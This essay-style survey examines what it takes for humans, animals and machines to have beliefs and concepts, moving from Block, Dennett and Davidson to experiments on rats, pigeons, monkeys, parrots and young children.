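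The machine would do well on tests that go beyond fixed questions. If you told it that your rabbit Snowy is white, later said that you had dyed her blue, and then asked what colour she is, it would answer "Blue", because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. It would seem to learn and draw inferences, although it only looks up the conversation in a list. Block thought the machine itself had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

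If we ask what ontology the machine has, we find nothing in it that functions as a lasting representation of Snowy. A person who hears about the dye in two different wordings will usually end up with the same belief about Snowy. In the machine, the two wordings lead to different places in the list, which need have nothing in common except the answers stored there. Changing one stored "Blue" to "Green" would change one answer in one conversation, whereas changing a person's belief about Snowy's colour would change what he said in any number of conversations.

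Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if people had only ten possible remarks at each of 80 turns, it would need 10⁸⁰ replies for the last turn alone, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was attacking the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly. The objection from size matters more when we are judging an actual system. If a system converses well over an unlimited range of subjects and fits in a room, it can't be working from a complete list of replies, so its good performance is some evidence that its inner states are organised economically, though not that they are organised like ours. Block's machine is also finite by design, and has no replies for a conversation that runs past an hour.

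### Belief as a pattern

Block assumes that how a system produces its behaviour matters to whether it thinks. Daniel Dennett gives the inner workings much less importance in his account of belief. In *True Believers* (1981) he described the *intentional stance*, a way of predicting what something will do. We assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that something has beliefs if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that beliefs are not fictions, because the patterns we pick out this way are really there in the behaviour, and someone who ignored them would miss something true.

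One of Dennett's examples is a chess program whose designer says that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent, yet no instruction in the program is to get the queen out early. The tendency results from many other instructions working together. Dennett thinks the program's pattern of play is enough to make the belief report true. Pylyshyn has a similar example from vision. The visual system usually interprets images as though light came from above, but nobody thinks it consults a stored statement about where light comes from. Pylyshyn takes this as a reason to distinguish a system that merely conforms to an assumption from one that explicitly represents it.

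On Dennett's view, two systems share a belief if ascribing it to each helps to predict what that system does. They share an ontology only in the sense that interpreting both in terms of the same kinds of thing works equally well, and they need have no inner parts in common. If two interpretations predict equally well, Dennett follows Quine and denies that any deeper fact decides between them. That sounds wrong for the version of COUNT that can no longer answer "How many?", because the number is plainly still in its memory. Dennett can agree that the number is there, but he would treat this as a fact about how the program is designed, not necessarily about what it believes.

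As Curry explains, Eric Schwitzgebel identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. If Curry believes that three cats are meowing in his kitchen, he tends to behave, reason and react as if they were. Since the pattern includes thoughts and feelings, two systems could behave alike outwardly but differ in what they believe. Block's machine, for example, would type all the right things about Snowy but presumably feel no surprise if she turned out to be green.

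Schwitzgebel holds that two creatures share a belief when they share enough of this pattern of dispositions, so sharing a belief comes in degrees. He accepts that a person or a dog can have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others, so that neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right. The dispositions might depend on neurons in one creature and on something different in another, and the view doesn't require a separate inner item for each thing the belief is about. On this view, two creatures that share beliefs about cats and kitchens have similar dispositions toward them, but the states that produce those dispositions may or may not divide the world in the same way.

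Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reject Schwitzgebel's dispositional account because they want beliefs to explain behaviour. They take a belief to be an inner state that causes the dispositions, so on their view two creatures with the same dispositions share a belief only if they also have inner states of the right kind. Curry proposes that the two sides are talking about different things. He separates *attitudes of belief*, which people ascribe to one another and to their pets, from *cognitive states of belief*, which some psychologists posit as working parts of the mind. Schwitzgebel could then be right about attitudes, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might be right about inner states.

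Ascribing an attitude to a system may tell us little about its ontology, as Curry's example of his own cats shows. At 7:28 in the evening they were meowing desperately because, he writes, they believed it was dinner time. They were wrong, since dinner was at nine. The belief is a good explanation of the meowing and allows for error, but it leaves open whether the cats have any notion of a time of day or only expect food when they are hungry and Curry is near the kitchen. Someone who asks whether cats and people share a concept of dinner time may be asking whether the same belief can be ascribed to both, or whether both have a notion of a time of day, and on Curry's proposal the answers can differ.

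### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Davidson argued that creatures we can understand can't be too different from us. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued against the idea that different people or cultures might organise the same experience through entirely different concepts. If that were possible, a speaker's ontology might have nothing in common with ours, however long we listened to her.

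Davidson asked what it could mean to say that a conceptual scheme organises the world. Someone organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and would not know what to do if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. Likewise, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it, and to describe two languages as sorting the same things differently, we have to be able to say what those things are. He also considered the idea that a scheme fits experience. He argued that this means only that the scheme is true, so a wholly alien scheme would be one that was largely true but could not be translated. He thought we cannot understand the idea of truth for a language apart from the idea of translating it.

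That leaves the possibility of partial differences, and here Davidson relied on what an interpreter has to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what it means to him and on what he believes, and that the interpreter starts out knowing neither. She can make progress only by assuming that he reasons consistently and that, for the most part, he believes what she would believe in his place. These assumptions are called the *principle of charity*. On Davidson's view, they are necessary because if we could find no consistency in what somebody said, there would be nothing to interpret.

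In his everyday example, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the handsome yawl. The two kinds of boat look alike and differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Either way, you can identify the disagreement only because you both believe that there is a boat, that it has masts and that it is moving past you.

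Davidson's argument therefore shows that an interpreter shares many beliefs with any speaker she can interpret, and enough logic to connect them. The two may still classify some things differently. Your friend may have no separate categories for yawls and ketches, and a sailor may have twenty kinds of boat where you have two. The argument does not establish that we share beliefs with Fido, because he does not speak. If an organism with the differently organised "belief store" that Stich imagined had no language, Davidson would not count it as a believer.

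Thomas Nagel thought Davidson's argument rested on a confusion between what there is and what we can understand. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, and if they accepted Davidson's view, they might conclude that there was nothing to understand. Other creatures might likewise understand things that we never could. Davidson could reply that the people in Nagel's example would still share many ordinary beliefs with us, about tables, dogs and the weather. But the example makes it hard to accept that a system has concepts only if we could understand them.

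Davidson accepted that rival interpretations can succeed equally well. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, and took meaning to be the structure that all successful interpretations share. The comparison suits permutations. Each Celsius reading corresponds to exactly one Fahrenheit reading (F = 1.8C + 32), much as a proxy function pairs each object with one substitute, and both readings describe the same temperature. The comparison suits the linguist's problem less well, because a speaker who counts one rabbit and a speaker who counts its parts would get different totals from the same field. If Evans is right, we would have some reason to believe one translation of "gavagai" and not the other.

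## Animal experiments that separate trained discrimination from belief

A linguist can keep asking a speaker "Gavagai?", but someone studying an animal's alarm call can observe only the call, what triggered it and what happened next. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) proposed a rule for inferring beliefs from such evidence. Roughly, we may say that an animal thinks that P only if "P" lets us bring a whole class of its behaviour under one description, and nothing simpler would do the same.

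### Bennett's rule

Bennett imagines an animal that makes a particular noise whenever it sees a black patch in the middle of a clear sky. The patch may simply trigger the noise, or the animal may want its group to be safe, think a predator is nearby and call to warn the others. A single call fits both explanations. In an earlier chapter, *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) described one-off episodes as uninterpretable.

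An experimenter can show the patch in other circumstances to see whether the animal still calls, and can look for other things that make it call. Suppose a rustle in the grass, a whiff of leopard and dozens of other stimuli all do. If they share some faint smell or high-pitched sound, a simple trigger is enough to explain the calls. But if all they have in common is that each gives the animal evidence of a predator, we need the words "there is a predator nearby" to describe the pattern, and Bennett thinks this entitles us to use those words to say what the animal believes.

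So an experimenter who follows the rule has to change what the animal sees, hears and smells while the fact stays the same, and change the fact while the stimulus stays the same. She also needs some check on what the animal wants, because otherwise she could explain any behaviour by inventing a suitable desire. In Bennett's example of an absurd explanation, the animal screams because it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle drop dead. To rule out such explanations, he relies on the fact that an animal's desires are fairly stable and change for reasons we can find out, such as a large meal.

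Morgan's policy of choosing the less demanding account has a limited role in this method. Bennett accepted it for years but came to regard it as advice about what to expect. If a "lower" and a "higher" hypothesis predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is right. Expecting the lower one to be right is good advice only because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple, and Bennett suspected that it was bad advice about young children and perhaps about chimpanzees.

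Sometimes the two hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour. Suppose that, on one hypothesis, an animal has the concepts *one*, *two* and *three* but not *four*. On the other, it also has *four*, but something prevents it from using the concept except when it compares groups of four with other groups. Bennett prefers the first because the second adds both a concept and an obstacle, and we need a reason to believe in the extra complexity. This reasoning would mislead us about the version of COUNT that can no longer answer "How many?", because that version does have both a number and an obstacle. Only someone who knew how COUNT worked inside would have the reason Bennett asks for.

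"Simpler" can also mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) distinguishes preferring one mechanism that explains many behaviours from preferring the least sophisticated mechanism. These preferences conflict in the case of the alarm calls, because forty separate reflexes are less sophisticated than a belief, but one belief covers all forty cases. Bennett's rule favours the belief. He was unsure what to say if we opened the animal's brain and found thousands of separate mechanisms, each handling one kind of input. Sometimes he was inclined to still say that the animal believed a predator was nearby, as Dennett presumably would.

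### Outcome devaluation

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food, or it may press out of *habit*, which in this research means that the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press without any thought of what follows. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished the two by changing what the rats wanted.

Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, and also gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then made one group averse to the pellets by pairing them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They made the control group averse to the free food instead. Finally, they let both groups press the lever again but delivered no food. The rats averse to the pellets pressed less than the rats averse to the free food. Adams and Dickinson got this result twice,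 once when the rats received the two foods on separate days and once when the foods strictly alternated within a session.

The final test had to be run without food. If pressing had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, and the weakening of a habit could have been mistaken for anticipation of the outcome. The control rats had been ill too, which rules out the possibility that illness made rats press less in general. In a later test, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

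The rats had learned at the lever that pressing brings pellets, and elsewhere that the pellets were bad. No one had ever punished them for pressing, so they must somehow have combined the two lessons. This satisfies the weaker version of the requirement that a belief have a place in inference. A rat that presses because it expects a pellet can also be wrong, as these rats were whenever they pressed during the final test, when no pellets came.

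#### Testing the belief as well as the desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used this work to say when we may explain what an animal does by its beliefs and desires. The animal must show that it knows how its action is related to the outcome and that it wants the outcome. *GOALIATH*, a review that sets out a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the *belief criterion* and the *desire criterion*. Devaluation changes the desire. An experimenter can test the belief by changing what the action does, for example by withholding food whenever the animal performs it (an *omission schedule*).

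Animals often do badly on omission schedules. Wayne Hershberger tested chicks with a food bowl that retreated when they ran towards it and came closer when they backed away. The chicks kept running at the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that a chick's approach does not depend on a belief that approaching gets it food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still reached the food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief.

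Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small lit shape signalled food. In the recorded trials, each peck at the shape cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked on every trial at first, so the shape stopped signalling food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the shape again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. It resumed pecking just when *not* pecking had been successful, which makes no sense if it pecked because it thought pecking would produce food.

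This is a good answer to Allen and Bekoff, but it doesn't show that the pigeon had no beliefs. The pigeon may well have expected food whenever the shape lit up, and that expectation could be true or false. It apparently lacked a belief about what its pecking did.

An animal can also fail a test because the experimenter made a mistake. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found that rats trained to work for sugar solution while hungry did not adjust properly when they became thirsty instead, unless they had already had a chance to consume the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience had never learned how good sugar solution is when they are thirsty, but an experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that they were acting out of habit. Heyes and Dickinson therefore recommend caution, but they argue that unless some result would make us stop attributing beliefs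 to an animal, we will have no grounds for refusing to attribute them to a sunflower that turns to the light.

#### Overtraining

Further training can make a rat's lever press look like a habit. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard finding that moderately trained rats press less for devalued food, while extensively trained rats carry on pressing. Watching two such rats before the devaluation, we might not be able to tell that only one of them expected food. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a version of the test in which each mouse was tested twice, once after filling up on the flavoured drink it had worked for and once after filling up on another flavour. The briefly trained mice pressed less after the drink they had worked for, even though they had drunk similar amounts of both.

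Overtraining does not always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the opposite result. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* is harder to reconcile with the standard account. It describes rats that ignored devaluation after only 2 or 8 sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it after 31. The rats with 31 sessions clearly preferred the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one. Rats with little training pressed much less selectively, so they can hardly have had a strong habit of pressing the trained lever.

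In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) address a problem with how researchers usually identify a habit, which is by an animal's failure on a test for goal-directed behaviour. They tried to find a positive sign instead. Their rats learned to make a different response to each of two signals, with both responses earning the same food. After the food was devalued, the rats kept responding and still matched each response to its signal. The matching is better evidence for a habit than persistence alone, because it shows that the signals were controlling the behaviour.

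#### People who keep pressing

Humans are useful subjects for this research because we can ask them what they expect. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people for either one or three days to press keys for two snacks. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack but the three-day group did not, as expected from the work on rats.

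Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. De Wit and her colleagues tried five times, twice with Tricomi's own task. In one of the other three experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, some over 6 training trials and others over 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to that side. The longer training did not make people more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also found no effect from a fivefold increase in training.

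Two later teams, which also failed to reproduce the effect of training, noticed that most of their participants hardly changed their pressing after eating the snack. They suggested that a single day of the task is enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the more ordinary explanation that these participants may still have had a reason to press. Someone who is full of crisps may want to win some to take home, may be bored, or may think that a high score will please the experimenter.

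To test this, they replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it lose the participant money. Among 107 students, they found no sign that overtraining made people less sensitive to the change. By their classification, 31 of the 55 students with one day of training clearly adjusted their behaviour, as did 40 of the 52 with three days, so longer training was, if anything, associated with more flexible behaviour. The students who adjusted least tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions.

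The second standard test has done no better. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) made responses prevent the reward, as on an omission schedule, but this did not reveal habits from extended training either. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, however, reports that overtrained people tended towards their practised responses when they answered within about a second, but hardly at all when they took about three seconds. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also claims success, and attributes earlier failures partly to short training in an unfamiliar laboratory. People surely have habits, but persisting with an action is poor evidence that it is habitual.

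When a rat adjusts to devaluation, we have evidence that it represents the outcome. When it doesn't adjust, it may be acting from habit, or it may have a goal we haven't thought of and can't ask it about, such as saving the pellets for later. Even a rat that passes the test may not be acting for reasons in the way a person does. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that some purposive actions can't be explained by either associations or reasons.

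### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at colour slides with people in them and to ignore slides without people. The people were near or far, clothed or naked, alone or in crowds, and often partly hidden. The pigeons learned to sort these slides and could then sort slides they had never seen. Herrnstein and other colleagues later obtained similar results with trees, bodies of water and one particular woman.

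The pigeons' pecking does not by itself show that they had a concept of a person or a tree. "The pigeon pecks at pictures of trees" stays true when we replace "pictures of trees" with any other description that fits the same slides, such as "pictures with a certain mixture of green patches and branching lines". Nobody found a single feature that all the tree slides shared, which by Bennett's rule counts a little in favour of a unifying description such as "tree". But a bird could sort the slides using a long list of features, each of which makes pecking slightly more likely.

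A pigeon could also rely on memory. William Vaughan and Sharon Greene showed in 1984 that pigeons can learn which of 320 slides to peck at even when the experimenters have divided them at random. A bird with that kind of memory might peck at a new slide because it looks like several old ones that brought food. New slides are therefore a weaker test than they appear, because they usually still resemble the old ones.

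Vaughan found a better test in 1988. He divided 40 slides of trees into two arbitrary sets and rewarded pigeons for pecking at one set. Then he repeatedly switched which set was rewarded. After many reversals, the birds needed to see only the first few slides of a session to respond correctly to the rest. What they learned about some members of a set changed how they treated the others, although no visible feature distinguished the two sets. This is close to the evidence we should look for to show that a state has a role in inference. But the pigeons' conclusion was always about whether to peck, and they had practised the reversal many times.

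Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber tested whether pigeons connect photographs of people with real people. They trained pigeons on photographs of people with some part missing, such as the head, and then showed them the missing part alone. Pigeons that knew real people tended to group it with the photographs of people, while those without the relevant experience of people did not. The first group could not have done this using only features learned from the training photographs, since the missing part had never appeared in them. If the finding is sound, it is better evidence that pigeons have something like a category of people than their sorting photographs correctly, however many they sort.

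### Same, different and entropy

Edward Wasserman, Michael Young and their colleagues tested pigeons on a more abstract distinction. They showed each bird a display of 16 computer icons. The bird got food for pecking one button if the icons were all identical, and another if they were all different. The pigeons learned this and did well above chance with new icons. One could describe this as learning what "same" and "different" mean.

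Young and Wasserman proposed that the birds were responding to the amount of variety in the display. They measured it by *entropy*, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of icons of kind i, and the entropy is in bits. With 16 identical icons there is only one kind, so p = 1 and the entropy is 0 bits, since log₂ 1 = 0. With 16 different icons, each kind makes up 1/16 of the display and log₂ (1/16) = −4, so the entropy is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits. With two different icons, each makes up half, so the entropy is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit.

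Suppose a bird has learned to peck "same" at 0 bits and "different" at 4 bits, and that it divides the range in the middle. Two different icons measure 1 bit, which falls in the lower half, so the bird should peck "same" even though the icons plainly differ.

| Display | Entropy (bits) | Bird with a boundary at 2 bits | Person who checks whether all the icons match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 | Same | Same |
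| 2 identical icons | 0 | Same | Same |
| 15 identical icons and 1 odd one | 0.34 | Same | Different |
| 2 different icons | 1 | Same | Different |
| 8 of one kind and 8 of another | 1 | Same | Different |
| 4 different icons | 2 | Either | Different |
| 16 different icons | 4 | Different | Different |

The pigeons behaved much as this predicts. When Young, Wasserman and a colleague reduced the number of icons, the birds remained accurate on identical icons but increasingly pecked "same" when the icons differed. When displays mixed repeated icons with single ones, the birds gradually chose "different" more often as the entropy rose. When Young and Wasserman gave similar displays to college students, most treated even a little variety as "different", though a minority behaved more like the pigeons.

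One rival explanation is that the pigeons respond to texture, since 16 different icons look rougher together than 16 identical ones. In another experiment, the pigeons saw the icons one after another, which left no overall texture to see, and they could still tell identical icons from varied ones. Entropy therefore seems to be a better explanation than texture. But the pigeons need not be calculating entropy itself, since some other measure of variety that rises and falls with it would fit the results as well.

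The pigeons and the students agree on the training displays but classify them on different grounds. Someone who saw only the displays of 16 would probably have credited both with the same pair of concepts. It would also be wrong to say that the pigeon mistakes two different icons for identical ones. On Dretske's theory, the training may have given the bird's inner state the function of indicating low variety. If so, the state is accurate when the bird pecks "same" at the pair, and only our label for the button is wrong.

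Pigeons can learn to compare two things, despite this result. Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright trained pigeons to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. After training on only eight pictures, the birds could not apply the rule to new ones. As the training set grew to several hundred, they came to do as well with new pictures as with old. So what pigeons learn depends heavily on what the training requires, and the displays of 16 did not require them to respond to just one difference.

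Honeybees can carry such a rule from one sense to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Martin Giurfa and colleagues in which bees passed a colour at an entrance and then had to choose the corridor with the same colour. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor that smelled like the entrance. Bees trained to choose the different colour chose the different smell. They could not have done this just by learning a list of colours. A bee might still manage without a concept of sameness if it could learn to fly towards or away from whatever it had just met. That rule is fairly abstract, but it is about where to fly and may not involve judging that two things match.

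### Noticing a mistake

In the 1920s, Otto Tinklepaugh let a macaque watch him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then hid the cups behind a screen and replaced the banana with lettuce. When he gave the monkey access to the cups, she lifted the correct one and reached out, but stopped when she saw the lettuce. She looked around and under the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people watching. She usually left the lettuce where it was. Monkeys that had seen him hide lettuce in the first place would take it and eat it.

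The monkey behaved differently towards the same piece of lettuce under the same cup, depending on what she had seen beforehand, so a simple disposition to take lettuce can't explain her behaviour. Her search under the cup suggests that she expected banana in particular. Animals do work less when a reward is worse than they are used to, but disappointment alone would give her no reason to look there. If she did expect banana, she was wrong about what was under the cup, even though her eyes and memory were working properly.

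Davidson would ask whether the monkey was surprised in his sense or only startled, and her searching doesn't settle that. She may have kept looking because she was still relying on her original belief that there was a banana, without ever thinking of that belief as a mistake. If she had concluded that she was wrong about the banana, she might have given up at once and eaten the lettuce.

Colin Allen proposed a more exact test in 1999, developing an idea he had published with Marc Hauser. He suggested that we can reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X if it meets three conditions:

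- It systematically distinguishes some Xs from some things that are not X.
- It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
- It learns to distinguish them better as a result of detecting those errors.

Allen offered these conditions as evidence for a concept, not as a definition of one. Herrnstein's pigeons meet the first. They also improve with practice, but they improve because food fails to arrive, and the experimenter decided which pecks to reward. To meet the second condition, a pigeon would have to detect its errors for itself. We could leave each photograph on the screen for a few seconds after the bird pecks and give it a second button to cancel its choice, with a small penalty for cancelling. If it cancelled wrong choices more often than right ones, including with new photographs, we would have some evidence that it could detect its errors before anyone corrected it.

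Robert Hampton ran a related experiment with two rhesus monkeys in 2001. Each monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a favourite food or decline the test and get a less attractive food. On some trials it had to take the test. Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on those they were forced to take. When Hampton left out the picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined more often. They could apparently tell something about how good their memory was, and not just how hard the test looked.

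Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such results show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some argue that animals can pass such tests by thinking only about the world, not about their own thoughts. A pigeon might cancel a choice because a second look at the photograph gives it a stronger urge to peck the other button. Carruthers's mechanism for detecting conflicts between contents might then detect the two conflicting responses and lead the pigeon to cancel.

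This objection is weaker against Allen's proposal than against Davidson's requirement. Allen wants evidence that the animal has a standard for what counts as a tree beyond its first reaction to a picture, and a pigeon that checks its first reaction against a closer look seems to have one. Neither Tinklepaugh's monkeys nor Hampton's clearly meet Davidson's requirement, and it is hard to see how a pigeon's use of a cancel button could show that it knew its belief had been false.

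### "A or B, not A, so B"

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus is supposed to have told of a hunting dog that follows its prey to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs the first two roads, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to reason that the prey took one of the three roads and did not take either of the first two, so it must have taken the third. Logicians call this form of argument the *disjunctive syllogism*. An animal that can use it has states with consequences for one another, which Brandom required and Bennett in 1976 thought animals lacked.

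In 2004 Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and showed chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans that one cup was empty. The apes tended to choose the other cup. Some also chose it when he only shook the empty cup and it made no sound.

An ape could succeed at this without any logic, by avoiding the cup it knows is empty and choosing the only other one. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out another possibility. The ape may have two separate thoughts, that there is maybe food in A and that there is maybe food in B. When it sees that A is empty, it drops the first thought, but the second remains a "maybe", and the ape never concludes that the food *must* be in B.

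Mody and Carey (2016) separated these explanations with four cups. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then showed the child that A was empty. One sticker must then be in B, while C and D each have an even chance of holding the other. A child who only avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer any of the other three, and should choose B a third of the time. Three-, four- and five-year-olds chose B more often than that. Two-and-a-half-year-olds did not reliably do so, although children of about that age can do the task with two cups.

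In 2019 Irene Pepperberg, working with Mody, Carey and others, gave the same problem to a grey parrot called Griffin. He chose the certain cup on most trials and did at least as well as five-year-old children. In 2021 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that olive baboons could solve a four-cup problem too. Griffin was only one bird, and he had spent years learning English labels for colours and shapes, so his success is weak evidence about parrots in general or about animals with no training in words. A subject that does many trials might also learn to take the cup next to the empty one. The first few trials, and trials on which that strategy would fail, are therefore more informative than the overall score.

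#### Guessing without a concept of possibility

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey argued in 2020 that young children and many animals may have no way of representing something as merely possible. On this account, if they don't know which of two cups holds a sticker, they imagine it in one cup and believe it is there, without treating this as a guess.

Leahy and Carey support this with a three-cup task. The experimenter puts one sticker in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups. A child who understands that either cup of the pair *might* be empty should always choose the single cup. A child who picks at random would choose it a third of the time. A child who guesses where the second sticker is, and forgets that this is a guess, thinks she knows two cups that hold stickers, so she should choose the single cup half the time. Three-year-olds choose it only a little more than half the time,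 although the task doesn't require them to rule out any cup.

The same reasoning applies to the four cups. When the child sees that A is empty, she concludes that the first sticker is in B. She has already guessed where the second one is, for example in C, so she chooses between B and C and picks B, the certain cup, half the time. Chance is a third, so a child can beat chance on Mody and Carey's test without treating C and D as alternatives. If a group chooses the certain cup only about half the time, that is no evidence of a concept of possibility. Griffin's much higher score is harder to explain this way.

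A different kind of experiment tests whether a subject prepares for two outcomes at once. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf (2016) dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. Most four-year-olds put a hand under each exit. Two-year-olds and apes usually covered only one, as we would expect if they had settled on one guess. But in 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees two pieces of food to protect from a human competitor. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when either might be the target than when they could be certain which one was. Leahy and Carey could reply that a chimpanzee might see both pieces as under threat, without understanding that the competitor would take one *or* the other. Still, this result fits poorly with the view that apes can consider only one outcome at a time.

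#### Logic or likelihood

Even a subject that always chose the certain cup might not be using the words "or" and "not" in any inner language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, José Bermúdez argues that reasoning of this kind requires thinking about thoughts, which in turn requires sentences. He proposes that an animal can instead recognise absence as a property that excludes presence, and learn that if food is absent from one place it will be present in another. That would be enough to solve Call's cup task.

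The philosopher Michael Rescorla suggested in 2009 that Chrysippus's dog might reason with probabilities. Suppose Griffin gives cups A and B a probability of 1/2 each, and does the same for C and D. When he sees that A is empty, the probability of B becomes (1/2) ÷ (1 − 1/2) = 1, while C and D stay at 1/2, so he takes B. He has kept two possibilities open and updated both correctly, but no part of his reasoning has the form "A or B".

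Nobody has found a way to separate these explanations with cups alone, because an animal that reasons well and one that calculates probabilities well would choose the same cup. Which explanation is right may not matter much to whether an animal's states can be true or false. If the dog at the crossroads has worked out by either method that the hare took the third road, and the hare has doubled back, the dog is mistaken.

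## Experiments on knowing one object under two appearances

Fido's owner comes home in a motorcycle helmet, and Fido growls at him. Fido would have wagged his tail if his owner hadn't been wearing the helmet. An experimenter can turn the substitution test into a similar test of behaviour. She replaces one appearance of a thing with another, rather than one name with another, and sees whether the subject acts differently.

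A different response doesn't by itself show that Fido has two ways of thinking of his owner. A frog that snaps at a dark fly may ignore a white one, and that only tells us what sets off the snap. A better test lets the subject find out that both appearances belong to one thing. Suppose Fido has learned that the figure in the helmet keeps liver treats in his left pocket. He has never found a treat on his owner and doesn't look for one. Then he watches the figure take off the helmet. If he now noses at his owner's left pocket, he has applied under one guise what he learned under the other. Two separate triggers, one for helmets and one for a familiar face, would not produce that. A second dog, who sees the helmeted man standing next to his owner, should leave the owner's pocket alone. (The experimenter would also have to do something about smell.)

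Cheng (2016), in *The Situational Structure of Primate Beliefs*, doubts that animals' beliefs involve guises. He proposes that a chimpanzee's belief relates it to a *state of affairs*, which consists of objects and their properties, not ways of presenting them. Part of his evidence is that chimpanzees remember briefly shown numerals better than people do, which suggests that they store information differently. But this does little to show that their beliefs lack guises. If Fido's beliefs also relate him to the man without a guise, he believes of one man both that he is a friend and that he is an intruder, and he seems to contradict himself, as Ralph did. A simpler explanation is that Fido has two ways of recognising the man and doesn't know that both pick out the same person.

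Most experiments with double appearances instead test whether the subject understands that *another* individual knows a thing under only one guise. A subject could fail such a test and still have beliefs under guises of its own, just as a helmet can fool Fido even if he has no idea that other dogs can be fooled too. Failure would show that the subject has no beliefs only if Davidson is right that believers must have the concept of belief.

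### Registration instead of belief

In the standard false-belief test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a drawer, and his mother moves it to a cupboard without his knowing. Children under about four usually say that Maxi will look in the cupboard. But in 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor searched in a place that did not fit her false belief, as if they had expected her to search where she believed the object was. Adults are also puzzling, because reasoning about beliefs takes them time and attention in many experiments, yet a footballer can fool a goalkeeper in a fraction of a second.

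Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Two systems for beliefs and belief-like states*, proposed that people have two systems for such tasks. One is slow and flexible, represents beliefs as such, and develops over several years along with language and self-control. The other is fast, makes few demands on memory, and may be present in infants and some other animals. It represents a simpler relation, *registration*, which they define in steps:

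- An agent *encounters* an object at a place when the object is within her *field*, a region of space around her that can be specified without mentioning anything psychological.
- She *registers* the object at that place if she encountered it there and has not since encountered it somewhere else.
- When she acts on the object, she will act as if it were where she registers it.

Maxi registers the chocolate in the drawer, so an observer who knows only these rules will expect him to go there. A registration can be incorrect, as this one is, which makes it a useful substitute for belief. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, compare the observer to someone who has no concept of toxins but avoids most poisonous food by treating foul-smelling food as dangerous.

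Registration fails as a substitute for belief when an agent doesn't realise that two appearances belong to one object. If Lois Lane believes that Superman is in the sky, it doesn't follow that she believes Clark Kent is. But if she registers Superman in the sky, she registers Clark Kent there, because registration, like standing to the left of someone, relates her to the man himself. An observer limited to registration therefore can't understand why Lois, with Superman in full view, keeps looking for Clark. By the substitution test, the fast system's attributions can only be transparent.

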